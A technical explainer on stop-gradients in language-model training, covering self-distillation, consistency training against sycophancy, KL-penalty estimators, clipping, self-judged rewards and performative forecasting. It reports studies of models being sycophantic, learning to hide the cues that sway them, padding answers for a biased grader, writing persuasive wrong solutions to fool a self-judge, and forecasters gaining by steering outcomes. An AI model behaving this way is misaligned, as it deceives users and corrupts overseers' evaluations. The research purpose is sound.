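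To address this, they train the student towards a blend of the teacher's and student's probabilities, with more weight on the student's where the two disagree strongly. With equal weights, the target for the faulty token in the earlier example would be 0.6 instead of 0.2. The method beat both SDPO and GRPO on science questions. But strong disagreement can mean that the teacher is correcting a serious mistake, as in that example, and blending then weakens the correction.

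It isn't even clear that the teacher needs the solution. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, replaced it with a worked solution to a different problem, and the prompt stated that this was not a hint. The teacher's weights were frozen. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Student's accuracy |
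|---|---|
| (Student before training) | 23.2% |
| Its solution | 30.8% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% |
| The same algebra solution every time | 35.8% |
| That algebra solution with an error in it | 36.0% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% |
| Only its final answer | 18.7% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 5.2% |
| Nothing | 1.2% |

With the larger Qwen3-8B, solutions to other problems raised accuracy from 28.5% to 55.8%, while the matching solutions raised it only to 45.0%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from how a model behaves when its context contains a substantial piece of mathematics. An irrelevant solution can't leak the answer, and an error in it did no visible harm.

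The drop to 1.2% in the last row suggests that small differences in the set-up can have large effects. The student and the frozen teacher start with the same weights, so if their prompts and processing were also identical, they would agree and the student would have nothing to learn. Ichihara and colleagues trained each version only once, so the differences of a point or less in the table could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the large drops.

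Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, kept the hints relevant but made them vaguer. Instead of the full solution, some teachers saw only a named strategy, a general framing of the problem or its category. The table gives the student's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, using its best checkpoint for each:

| Teacher's hint | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
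|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The full solution caused the largest initial disagreement between teacher and student at every model size, but it produced the best student only at the smallest size. A large initial loss therefore doesn't mean the student has more of value to learn. Most of the differences are small, though in repeated runs the two larger models also did better with the framing and category hints than with the full solution.

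Showing the teacher the final answer worked about as well as showing it the full solution in Tian and colleagues' experiment, but it lowered accuracy in Ichihara and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B. One difference is that Tian and colleagues' teacher used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the student didn't. Ichihara and colleagues found that with this mismatch, a smaller model improved even when its teacher saw only the problem. Tian and colleagues' student may therefore have learned from the teacher's thinking mode as well as from the hint.

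### Consistency training against sycophancy

Self-distillation can also teach a model to ignore information. Language models are often sycophantic. A model may answer a question correctly on its own but give a wrong answer if the user mentions preferring it. Consistency training uses the model's behaviour on the plain question (the clean prompt) as the target for its behaviour on the same question with the user's opinion added (the wrapped prompt).

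The placement of the stop-gradient determines which behaviour changes. Suppose a model picks a certain wrong answer 5% of the time on the clean prompt and 40% of the time on the wrapped one, and the loss is the squared difference between these rates. If training could adjust both rates directly, then without a stop-gradient they would move equally fast and meet at 22.5%. The model would be less sycophantic but would make more mistakes on clean prompts. With a stop-gradient on the clean rate, the wrapped rate falls to 5%. With the stop-gradient on the wrapped rate instead, the clean rate rises to 40%. The loss reaches zero in all three cases, so the choice of target determines whether the model ends up with the good behaviour.

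In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two ways for a language model to teach itself. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) collects the model's responses to clean prompts before training starts, then trains the model to give the same responses to wrapped versions of those prompts. The targets are fixed text, so no gradient can reach them.

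Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal state instead of its words. At each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers, its activations, which every layer updates. ACT's loss is the average over layers and token positions of

‖h_θ(wrapped prompt) − sg(h_θ₀(clean prompt))‖²

where h is the activations, θ the weights in training and θ₀ the initial weights. The stop-gradient is strictly redundant here, because training never changes θ₀. Freezing the weights also rules out the kind of drift that SDPO's teacher showed. The loss covers only the text at the end that both prompts share, since matching at all positions made training diverge.

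Before building ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea without training. They copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Copying the activations at only one middle layer raised the share to 65%.

For the training experiments, they used questions where the user preferred a wrong answer, and then tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table gives the share of questions on which each model resisted the user's suggestion:

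| Model | No training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

The two methods worked about equally well, with gains of 9 to 15 points for the Gemma models and much less for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already fairly resistant. For Gemma 2 2B, ACT gave less than half the improvement that copying the activations did. The methods also seem to work differently inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while ACT kept them close together.

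Fixed targets don't guarantee that the model's behaviour on clean prompts stays the same, because the same weights handle both kinds of prompt. MMLU accuracy without any user suggestions changed by between −2.5 and +1.9 points. But when Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of its own, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it also became more sycophantic.

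Consistency training can't correct answers that are already wrong on the clean prompt. It would only make the model give them more reliably, so Irpan and colleagues note that the method assumes the model already behaves well on clean prompts.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that matching whole responses can also hide sycophancy. The clean prompt doesn't contain the user's opinion, so a response to it never mentions one. BCT therefore trains the model not to mention the opinion, even if the opinion still affects its answer. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B, BCT reduced how often the models mentioned such a cue when the cue had changed their answer.

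Their alternative matches only how often the model picks the suggested answer. It samples many responses to both prompts and rewards each response to the wrapped prompt by

−(p − p_ref)·(T − p)

where p is the rate on the wrapped prompt, p_ref is the rate on the clean prompt, and T is 1 if this response picked the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. With rates of 40% and 5%, picking it earns −0.21 and not picking it earns 0.14. Clean responses earn nothing, so the reward directly moves only the wrapped rate. The clean rate can still drift through the shared weights. Imran and colleagues describe an optional extra reward to hold it in place, but didn't use it in their experiments.

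Training used one kind of cue, and testing used five others. Rate matching reduced sycophancy on the new cues about as much as BCT did in Llama, and more than BCT did in GPT OSS, where BCT didn't reduce it on average. Rate matching didn't significantly reduce how often either model mentioned any of the new cues, although GPT OSS mentioned the training cue less. BCT needed about 2,000 questions, while rate matching needed only 64, but the model had to write 256 responses to each of those 64.

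## Which quantities are held constant in reinforcement learning for language models, and what does that reward?

SDPO scores each token by comparing the model's own predictions with and without feedback. More often, reinforcement learning gets its scores from a grader. The model writes a response y to a prompt x, the grader gives the response a reward R, and training minimises the loss

−sg(A)·log π(y | x)

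Here π(y | x) is the probability of the whole response. A is the advantage, R − b, where the baseline b estimates the expected reward for this prompt. The gradient of the loss is −A·∇log π(y | x), so training makes a response more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below.

*iGRPO* (2026) explains that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so ∇log π averages to zero, and so does any constant times it. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward as the baseline, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response out of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful response then has an advantage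 of 1.73, and the others each have −0.58.

If the grader is a program that checks the answer, the reward has no derivative to block. The baseline does have one if it comes from a value network V. The loss is −(R − V)·log π, and its derivative with respect to V is log π, which is negative. If that gradient reached the value network, gradient descent would raise V at every step, regardless of the reward. Systems with a value network therefore hold V constant in this loss and train the network on a separate one.

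The value of the policy loss is a poor measure of progress. The advantages of a group's four responses sum to zero, so if the responses are equally likely, the loss is zero no matter how good they are.

The score-function gradient still trains the model to obtain reward, even though no gradient passes through the grader. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a grader that gave higher scores to longer responses whether or not they were better reasoned. Training could therefore lead the model to pad its answers. Attempts to remove the bias before training often failed, so the developers monitored response length during training and recalibrated the grader when responses grew longer but the model did no better at the task.

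### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Training for reward alone can degrade a model's language, lead it to exploit flaws in the grader or erase earlier skills. Many developers therefore subtract a penalty, β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π_ref is a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training, and β sets the penalty's strength. Computing this divergence exactly would mean adding up terms for every possible response, so they estimate it from the responses that the model has sampled. Two estimates are common:

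K1 = log(π/π_ref)

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

Both equal the true divergence on average. K3 is never negative, and it usually varies less from sample to sample.

Estimates with the same average can still give different updates. The parameters affect the average of an estimate K in two ways, by changing its value for a given response and by changing how often the model writes that response:

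∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K·∇log π]

Adding K to the loss and differentiating it gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling. Subtracting K from the reward treats K as a constant, which gives only the second term.

For K1, the first term is zero, because the reference model's probabilities don't depend on the parameters and ∇K1 is therefore just ∇log π, which averages to zero. The second term is the whole gradient, so K1 belongs in the reward, behind a stop-gradient. In the loss, K1 lowers the probability of whatever the model sampled, regardless of how probable the reference model makes it. These changes cancel on average and add only noise.

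For example, suppose a response is one of two single tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. K1 is −0.470 for the first token and 0.916 for the second, while K3 is 0.130 and 0.316. Both pairs average 0.223, the true divergence.

The network computes these probabilities from two numbers called logits. Raising the first token's logit changes the log-probability of the first token at a rate of 0.5 and that of the second at −0.5. With K1 in the reward, the penalty's derivative in this logit is

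½·(−0.470)·0.5 + ½·0.916·(−0.5) = −0.347

The negative sign means that gradient descent raises the logit, which moves the policy towards the reference model. For K3 in the loss, ∇K3 equals (1 − π_ref/π)·∇log π, so the derivative is

½·(−0.6)·0.5 + ½·0.6·(−0.5) = −0.300

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried both estimates in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, generating fresh responses for each update. The table sets their results beside the derivatives in the two-token example:

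| Estimate and place | Average value | Derivative | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True penalty | 0.223 | −0.347 | |
| K1 in the reward | 0.223 | −0.347 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0.223 | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.223 | −0.047 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 0.223 | −0.300 | Stable |

Some runs with K1 in the loss stayed stable and performed about as well as runs with no penalty, which is expected because K1's gradient averages zero.

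Training with K3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every penalty strength. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the high bias and variance of K3's gradient. In the two-token example, its derivative has the right sign but is far too small, and the sign can be wrong when the policy has drifted further. Suppose the reference model gives both tokens a probability of 0.5, but the policy now gives them 0.99 and 0.01. K1 for the second token is −3.9, so it acts as a bonus for choosing a token the policy now rarely samples. K3 for the same token is 45, a large penalty, so in the rare cases when the policy samples this token, the update makes it even less likely. The average derivative with respect to the first token's logit is −0.44, while the true penalty's is +0.05, so K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model.

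### A penalty with the two models swapped

Training with K3 in the loss is stable because K3's gradient is the gradient of a different penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π), which has the two models in the opposite order. This penalty is also lowest when the policy matches the reference model, but it leads to a different compromise between the penalty and the reward.

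In the example with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, suppose the second token has a reward of 1 and the first has a reward of 0. With β = 1, the true penalty leads to a 40% probability for the second token, and the swapped penalty leads to 45%. With β = 0.2, which allows more drift, the probability is 97% under the true penalty and 85% under the swapped one.

Tang and Munos found a similar pattern in language models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, the correct gradient and K3 in the loss gave about the same reward for the same amount of drift, and K1 in the loss gave the least. They then used the penalty alone to train an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The two models started far apart, and this time the correct gradient reduced the divergence while K3 made little progress.

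In ordinary reward training at β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues found that Qwen did better with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, with average relative gains of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. They also put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. In the two-token example, these terms are −0.047 and −0.300, which add up to the correct −0.347. Using K3 in both places also beat using it in the loss alone, even though training had collapsed with K3 only in the reward. This is good evidence that the term missing from the loss-only version matters.

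A correct gradient doesn't guarantee that the penalty helps, though. Larger values of β lowered scores in these experiments, and training without any penalty did best in a test on predicting the behaviour of code. The penalty was more useful when the responses came from an older version of the model, several updates behind the one in training. In that setting, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilised some runs that were otherwise unstable.

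Stop-gradients make it possible to choose an estimate's gradient separately from its value. Tang and Munos give sg(log(π/π_ref))·log π as a loss with the correct gradient. Another option is K2, which is half the square of K1. Its average in the two-token example is 0.265, not 0.223, but differentiating it gives K1·∇log π and so the correct −0.347. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, construct an estimate with both the right value and the right gradient:

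K4 = (π/sg(π))·sg(log(π/π_ref))

The first factor always equals 1, so K4 has the same value as K1, but the factor's derivative is ∇log π.

### Drift in later tokens

An early token in a response affects how far the later tokens drift. K1 in the reward penalises each token for its own drift and that of all later tokens. A token-level penalty in the loss treats the earlier text as fixed, as SDPO does, and penalises only the current token's drift.

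Zhang and Ba argue for the token-level penalty when models write long chains of reasoning and the reward is reliable, even though the other version matches the stated objective. Their method also replaces the fixed reference model with an EMA copy of the policy. Because this copy follows the policy, the penalty depends more on how quickly the model changes than on how far it has moved in total, so the model can drift a long way if it drifts slowly. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a small reasoning model scored 53.9% with their method and 50.8% with GRPO. The method changes both the reference model and how the penalty is estimated, so this result doesn't show that the token-level penalty caused the improvement. The comparison between K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss has the same problem, because the two differ both in the order of the models and in whether they count later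 drift.

K3 can also become very large when applied to a whole response at once, because it exponentiates the difference in log-probability. If the reference model's log-probability is higher by 0.1 at each of 100 tokens, K3 is about 0.005 per token, or 0.5 in total. Computed from the total difference of 10, K3 is about 22,000, while K2 is 50. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, encountered this problem with diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. When they trained one on Sudoku, training collapsed with K1 in the loss, stagnated at a low reward with K3, and was stable with K2.

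### Responses from an older version of the model

Generating responses is slow, so developers often use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly older policy, π_old. To correct for this, developers multiply each token's contribution by an importance weight, r = π/π_old. If a token was 10% likely when the model sampled it and is 15% likely now, r is 1.5.

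Large weights make training noisy. PPO, a widely used algorithm from 2017, limits them by using the smaller of two quantities as the objective to be maximised:

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

The clip function replaces any r outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2, the advantage A is positive and r has risen above 1.2, the objective is 1.2·A, which doesn't depend on the parameters, so the token's gradient is zero. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once r has fallen below 0.8. PPO therefore stops reinforcing a change once the policy has moved far enough on the current batch.

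This limit affects rare tokens most. A token whose probability rises from 1% to 2% has a weight of 2 and drops out of the update, while a token that starts at 90% can never reach a weight above 1.11. In the MiniMax-M1 experiments, the rare tokens included words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which a model uses to question its own reasoning. They tended to drop out after the first of 16 updates on each batch. The developers concluded that clipping was the main reason GRPO, which uses the same clipping, had failed to teach long reasoning.

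Their alternative, CISPO, puts the limit on the weight instead:

−sg(clip(r))·A·log π

CISPO's stop-gradient makes the weight a constant, so a token whose weight exceeds the limit still contributes, with the limit as its weight. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) proves that GRPO's clipped objective can also be written with a constant weight, which is r for most tokens and zero for those that clipping removes. For a rewarded token with r = 2 and a limit of 1.2, the weight is therefore 0 in GRPO and 1.2 in CISPO.

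In CISPO's loss, the stop-gradient is essential. Without it, and with r below the limit, the gradient would be

−r·(1 + log π)·A·∇log π

The factor 1 + log π is negative for any token with a probability below about 37%. Without the stop-gradient, training would therefore make uncommon tokens less likely when they led to a reward, the opposite of what the developers want. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which describes later models trained with CISPO, also says the stop-gradient keeps extra terms out of the update.

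MiniMax compared the methods by training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, CISPO clearly beat GRPO after the same number of training steps. It also matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper limit, in half as many steps. The comparison covered only one model and one test, but the results fit the lost-token explanation.

CISPO's gradient is slightly biased, because the limited weights no longer fully correct for sampling from the older policy. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. Unlike PPO, CISPO keeps reinforcing a rewarded token at every update on the batch, however much more likely the token has become. Other methods are stricter than PPO. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes one that computes a single weight for the whole response and drops all the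 response's tokens from the reward gradient if that weight is outside the accepted range.

### Rewards that depend on the model's own weights

So far the reward has come from outside the model. If the model helps to compute its own reward, the gradient of the average reward has two terms, like that of the KL estimates:

∇E[R] = E[R·∇log π] + E[∇R]

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. *REAL* (2026) points out that this is correct when the second term is zero. With a stop-gradient on the reward, the model learns to write responses that score well. Without the stop-gradient, training also changes the part of the model that produces the score.

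*REAL* trains models to grade text on a numerical scale. The model writes out its reasoning and predicts a score ŷ, and its reward is −(ŷ − y*)², where y* is the correct score. The gradient of the expected reward has two terms. If the correct score is 4 and the model predicts 3, the first term changes how likely the model is to reason that way again, and the second raises the prediction itself, much as ordinary supervised training would.

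Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the same two terms to train reasoning in subjects where a program can't easily check the answer. In their method, VeriFree, the model writes its reasoning z but no answer. The software then appends the reference answer a* and takes as the reward the probability that the model gives it, π(a* | x, z). The gradient is the average of

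R·(∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a* | x, z))

Suppose a model uses two lines of reasoning equally often, and gives the reference answer a probability of 0.6 after the first and 0.2 after the second. If the reward, which is this probability, were treated as a constant when computing the gradient, training would teach the model to always use the first line. The probability of the reference answer would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 and stay there, apart from side effects through shared weights. Differentiating the reward also teaches the model to give the reference answer more often after the first line.

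The answer term replaces part of normal reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its answer too and the score-function gradient trains it. VeriFree doesn't sample the answer, so the answer is trained only if the gradient passes through the reward. Zhou and colleagues prove that if there is only one correct way to write the answer, VeriFree's gradient has the same average as that of training with an exact-match grader, and equal or lower variance. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a separate model as the grader. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the two methods were about equal.

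Some earlier methods use the logarithm of this probability as the reward, which gives the answer term a weight of 1 however poor the reasoning is. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning ends with 7 apples but the reference answer is 6. The logarithmic reward trains the model to answer 6 anyway, which could teach it to disregard its own reasoning. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.01 after that reasoning, VeriFree gives the answer term a weight of only 0.01.

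*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) found less harm than this suggests on problems with short answers. On mathematics problems, a small Llama model trained with the logarithmic reward got 43.3% right when it always chose the most likely token, compared with 42.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But when it sampled its answers instead, it got 34.7% right, compared with 41.4%. The logarithm heavily penalises confident errors, so the model spreads its probability over more answers.

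When the same model trained on mathematical proofs, which are long answers, its reasoning shrank from an average of 474 tokens to 9. It then predicted the reference proofs about as well as a model trained to write them with no reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that even before training, longer reasoning went with a lower probability for the reference answer, so the reasoning term alone would favour shorter reasoning. The answer term may therefore not be the cause, even though it can improve the answer without any help from the reasoning. When they first taught the model to write proofs after reasoning, the reasoning did not shrink, but the final results were no better, and they say they have no complete explanation.

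In other cases, differentiating the reward leads to the wrong result. *SanSi* (2026) trains a model to choose among listed options and to give each a well-calibrated probability. A reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one would push the probability of the best option to 100%. *SanSi* therefore subtracts the probability the model gave its choice from this reward.

Suppose two options are correct 80% and 20% of the time in cases that look alike to the model. If the model gives an option probability p and that option is correct with frequency d, the average reward for choosing it is d − p. With p held constant in the reward, training settles only where d − p is the same for both options, which is when the model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. *SanSi* shows that this update follows the gradient of the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate stated probabilities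 are. If gradients also flowed through p in the reward, training would maximise the average reward, which is highest at 65% and 35%. The model would be underconfident because understating its confidence reduces the amount subtracted. In three pairs of runs, *SanSi*'s method gave better-calibrated probabilities than supervised training, with about the same accuracy.

Differentiating the reward is most dangerous when the model judges its own answers without a reference answer. The model could then increase its reward by becoming more likely to approve every answer, without improving any of them. A stop-gradient on the reward prevents the update from directly encouraging this, but the model is still rewarded for writing wrong answers that the judge will accept.

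*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used Gemma-3-12B both to solve school mathematics problems and to judge the solutions. In three of five runs, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the share that were correct didn't change significantly. In those runs, the judge accepted 75–82% of wrong answers after training, up from 54% before.

The solutions themselves had become more persuasive. When a different model, Qwen3-4B, judged the solutions from two of these runs, it accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong ones, up from 35% before training. But when Qwen had to solve each problem before seeing the solution, it accepted no more than 1% of the same wrong answers.

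## Does a stop-gradient keep a predictor from influencing the events it predicts?

A model that judges its own answers can raise its reward by becoming more persuasive. A forecaster has no judge to persuade because its score depends on what happens, but a public forecast can change what happens. If a newspaper's AI announces that a bank run is likely, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. Researchers call predictions that affect their own outcomes "performative".

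A scoring rule scores a stated probability against the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The squared error (p − y)² is strictly proper, where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 40% chance regardless of the forecast, a forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.24 and a forecast of 30% has 0.25.

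The guarantee fails if the forecast affects the event. McCarthy assumed in 1956 that it does not, and most work on scoring rules still does the same, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) showed that without this assumption, strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

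### A forecast that changes the odds

Suppose that announcing p gives an event the true probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The expected squared error is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)·(1 − f(p)) = 0.2 + 0.1p

The first term on the left measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second is the noise floor.

| Announced probability | True probability | Error term | Noise floor | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
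| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Announcing 0 gets the best score, even though it is inaccurate: the event then happens 20% of the time. This is the performative optimum, the forecast that scores best when its effect on the event is taken into account. The only accurate forecast is 0.4, which scores worse because it raises the event's probability to 40% and so makes the event harder to predict. The coin-tossing estimate had the same problem, but there the model made its target less noisy inside the loss rather than by changing the world.

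The derivative of the expected loss depends on whether the update includes the forecast's effect on the event:

- Full gradient: 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)·(1 − 2p) = 0.1
- f(p) held constant: 2(p − f(p)) = p − 0.4

The factor 1 − 2p is the loss if the event happens, (1 − p)², minus the loss if it doesn't, p². For forecasts below 50%, the loss is higher if the event happens, so the full gradient favours making the event less likely. It pushes p all the way down to 0. With f(p) held constant, the update is zero only at p = 0.4, and with a step size of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap.

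Announcing 0 halves the chance of the event compared with the honest forecast. The incentive to do so doesn't depend on which outcome is better, though the lower chance might be welcome if the event is a bank run. If f(p) is instead 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected loss becomes 0.3 − 0.1p. The performative optimum is then to announce 100%, which makes the true probability 80%, compared with 60% under the honest forecast.

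### Could another scoring rule fix this?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied whether a different scoring rule would make honesty optimal. They count a forecast p as honest if it is a fixed point, p = f(p), meaning it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. A continuous f always has a fixed point, so an honest forecast exists, but for every strictly proper rule they construct an f whose only fixed point is not the performative optimum. They also prove that if f is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the optimum is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

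In the formulas above for the squared error, p − f(p) is zero at a fixed point, so the full gradient reduces to f′(p)·(1 − 2p). This is zero only if a small change in the forecast doesn't change the event's probability or if the forecast is exactly 50%.

The error can't be arbitrarily large. For two outcomes and the squared error, the bound in Oesterheld and colleagues amounts to

|p − f(p)| ≤ L·|p − ½|

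where L is the steepest slope of f. In the example, this allows an error of 0.25 at p = 0, and the actual error is 0.2. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The optimal forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers.

With only two outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the optimum as close to honesty as desired, if there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. But the rule has to penalise errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a mistake near two thirds and a few cents for the same mistake near one half, and a model trained on such a rule might learn little where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule works for every f. Even when a rule brings the optimum close to a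 fixed point, the forecaster still prefers some fixed points to others and will choose an extreme one. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore turn from changing the score to changing how the forecaster optimises it.

### The stop-gradient in ordinary training

The honest update here doesn't require a programmer to write a stop-gradient. Suppose a model announces p, someone records the outcome y, and training takes a gradient step on (p − y)². The outcome may have depended on p, but that dependence occurred in the world and the software's computation graph doesn't include it. The loss therefore treats y as a constant, and its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − y).

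At p = 0.2, the event happens 30% of the time. The derivative is −1.6 when it happens and 0.4 when it doesn't, which averages −0.2. This equals p − 0.4, the derivative with f(p) held constant. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in general, the average of the gradients on sampled outcomes equals the gradient of the expected score with a stop-gradient on f(p). This also holds for batches of outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that, under some smoothness conditions, a forecaster trained on its average loss over all past outcomes can likewise settle only at a fixed point.

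The missing term is the same one that automatic differentiation left out of the KL penalty when K1 was in the loss. In the penalty, it accounted for how the parameters changed the frequency of each response, and here it accounts for how the forecast changes the frequency of each outcome. Omitting it was a mistake in the penalty but is useful here, because the term would reward the forecaster for influencing the outcome instead of forecasting it honestly.

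A policy gradient restores the term that the stop-gradient removes. Suppose a model chooses at random between announcing 0 and announcing 0.4, and its reward is minus the squared error. The average reward is −0.20 for announcing 0 and −0.24 for announcing 0.4. With a baseline of −0.22, the advantages are 0.02 and −0.02, so training makes the false forecast of 0 more likely. Learning a value for every possible forecast p from random trials also favors 0, because the values converge to −(0.2 + 0.1p), which is highest at p = 0. Both methods therefore reinforce forecasts that score well because of their effect on the event.

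This matters for language models, which often write a forecast as text and then receive its score as a reward. If the questions are about events already settled, the forecast can't change them and the two kinds of training favour the same honest answer, but they differ when people see and react to the forecasts during training. Where a score can't be differentiated, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest keeping the stop-gradient through decoupled approval, a reinforcement-learning method that separates the action taken from the one evaluated. They also warn that an outer loop, such as a search for the training settings with the best total score, would favour forecasters that exploit their influence.

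### Stable predictions are the honest ones

A forecast p\* is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better against the outcomes that p\* produces. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, where p\* = f(p\*), because f(p\*) is the only best forecast when f(p\*) is held constant.

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe this as a game. A predictor chooses p to score well against a belief q, and a world model chooses q to match f(p). In the example, the predictor's best reply is p = q and the world model's is q = 0.2 + 0.5p. Both hold only when p = q = 0.4, so this is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. This result requires the players to move simultaneously. If the predictor moves first, knowing that the world model will adjust, it chooses p = 0.

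The game can describe either a training procedure or the reasoning of a trained model. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a model trained only on historical data might learn an accurate picture of the world and learn to match its forecasts to that picture. Training wouldn't reward it for steering events, because the data is already fixed. If people then used the model for forecasts that do affect events, each draft forecast would change its picture of the world, so it could settle only on a fixed point. But training doesn't determine how a model reasons in situations that training didn't cover, and Treutlein and Hudson say the game's outcome depends on what the model has learned.

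The same distinction appears in how one measures regret, the amount by which a forecaster did worse than the best alternative. One definition judges every alternative by the outcomes that actually occurred. If a forecaster in the example announces 0 every time, the event happens 20% of the time and the average loss is 0.20 per round. A forecast of 0.2 would have lost 0.16 against those outcomes, so the regret is 0.04. Announcing 0.4 has no regret. The second definition judges each alternative by the outcomes it would itself have caused, which gives announcing 0 no regret and announcing 0.4 a regret of 0.04. Oesterheld and colleagues use the first definition and prove that, under continuity and boundedness conditions, average regret goes to zero exactly when average prediction error does. Even then, the forecasts may keep switching between fixed points.

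Forecasters can also end up near a fixed point because each has little influence. In a simple prediction market, the public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, and each trader wants the best score. With two equal traders in the example, both announce 30%, and the true probability is 35%. With ten, they announce about 38.9%, and the true probability is about 39.4%. A single large trader can still pull the market's forecast away from the true probability, although the small traders' own forecasts will then be accurate.

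### When training reaches a fixed point

One way to look for a fixed point is to retrain completely after each announcement, setting the next forecast to the probability that the last one produced. In the example, the forecasts are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, and the error halves each time. This method converges to a fixed point from any starting forecast if the slope of f is always between −L and L for some L below 1.

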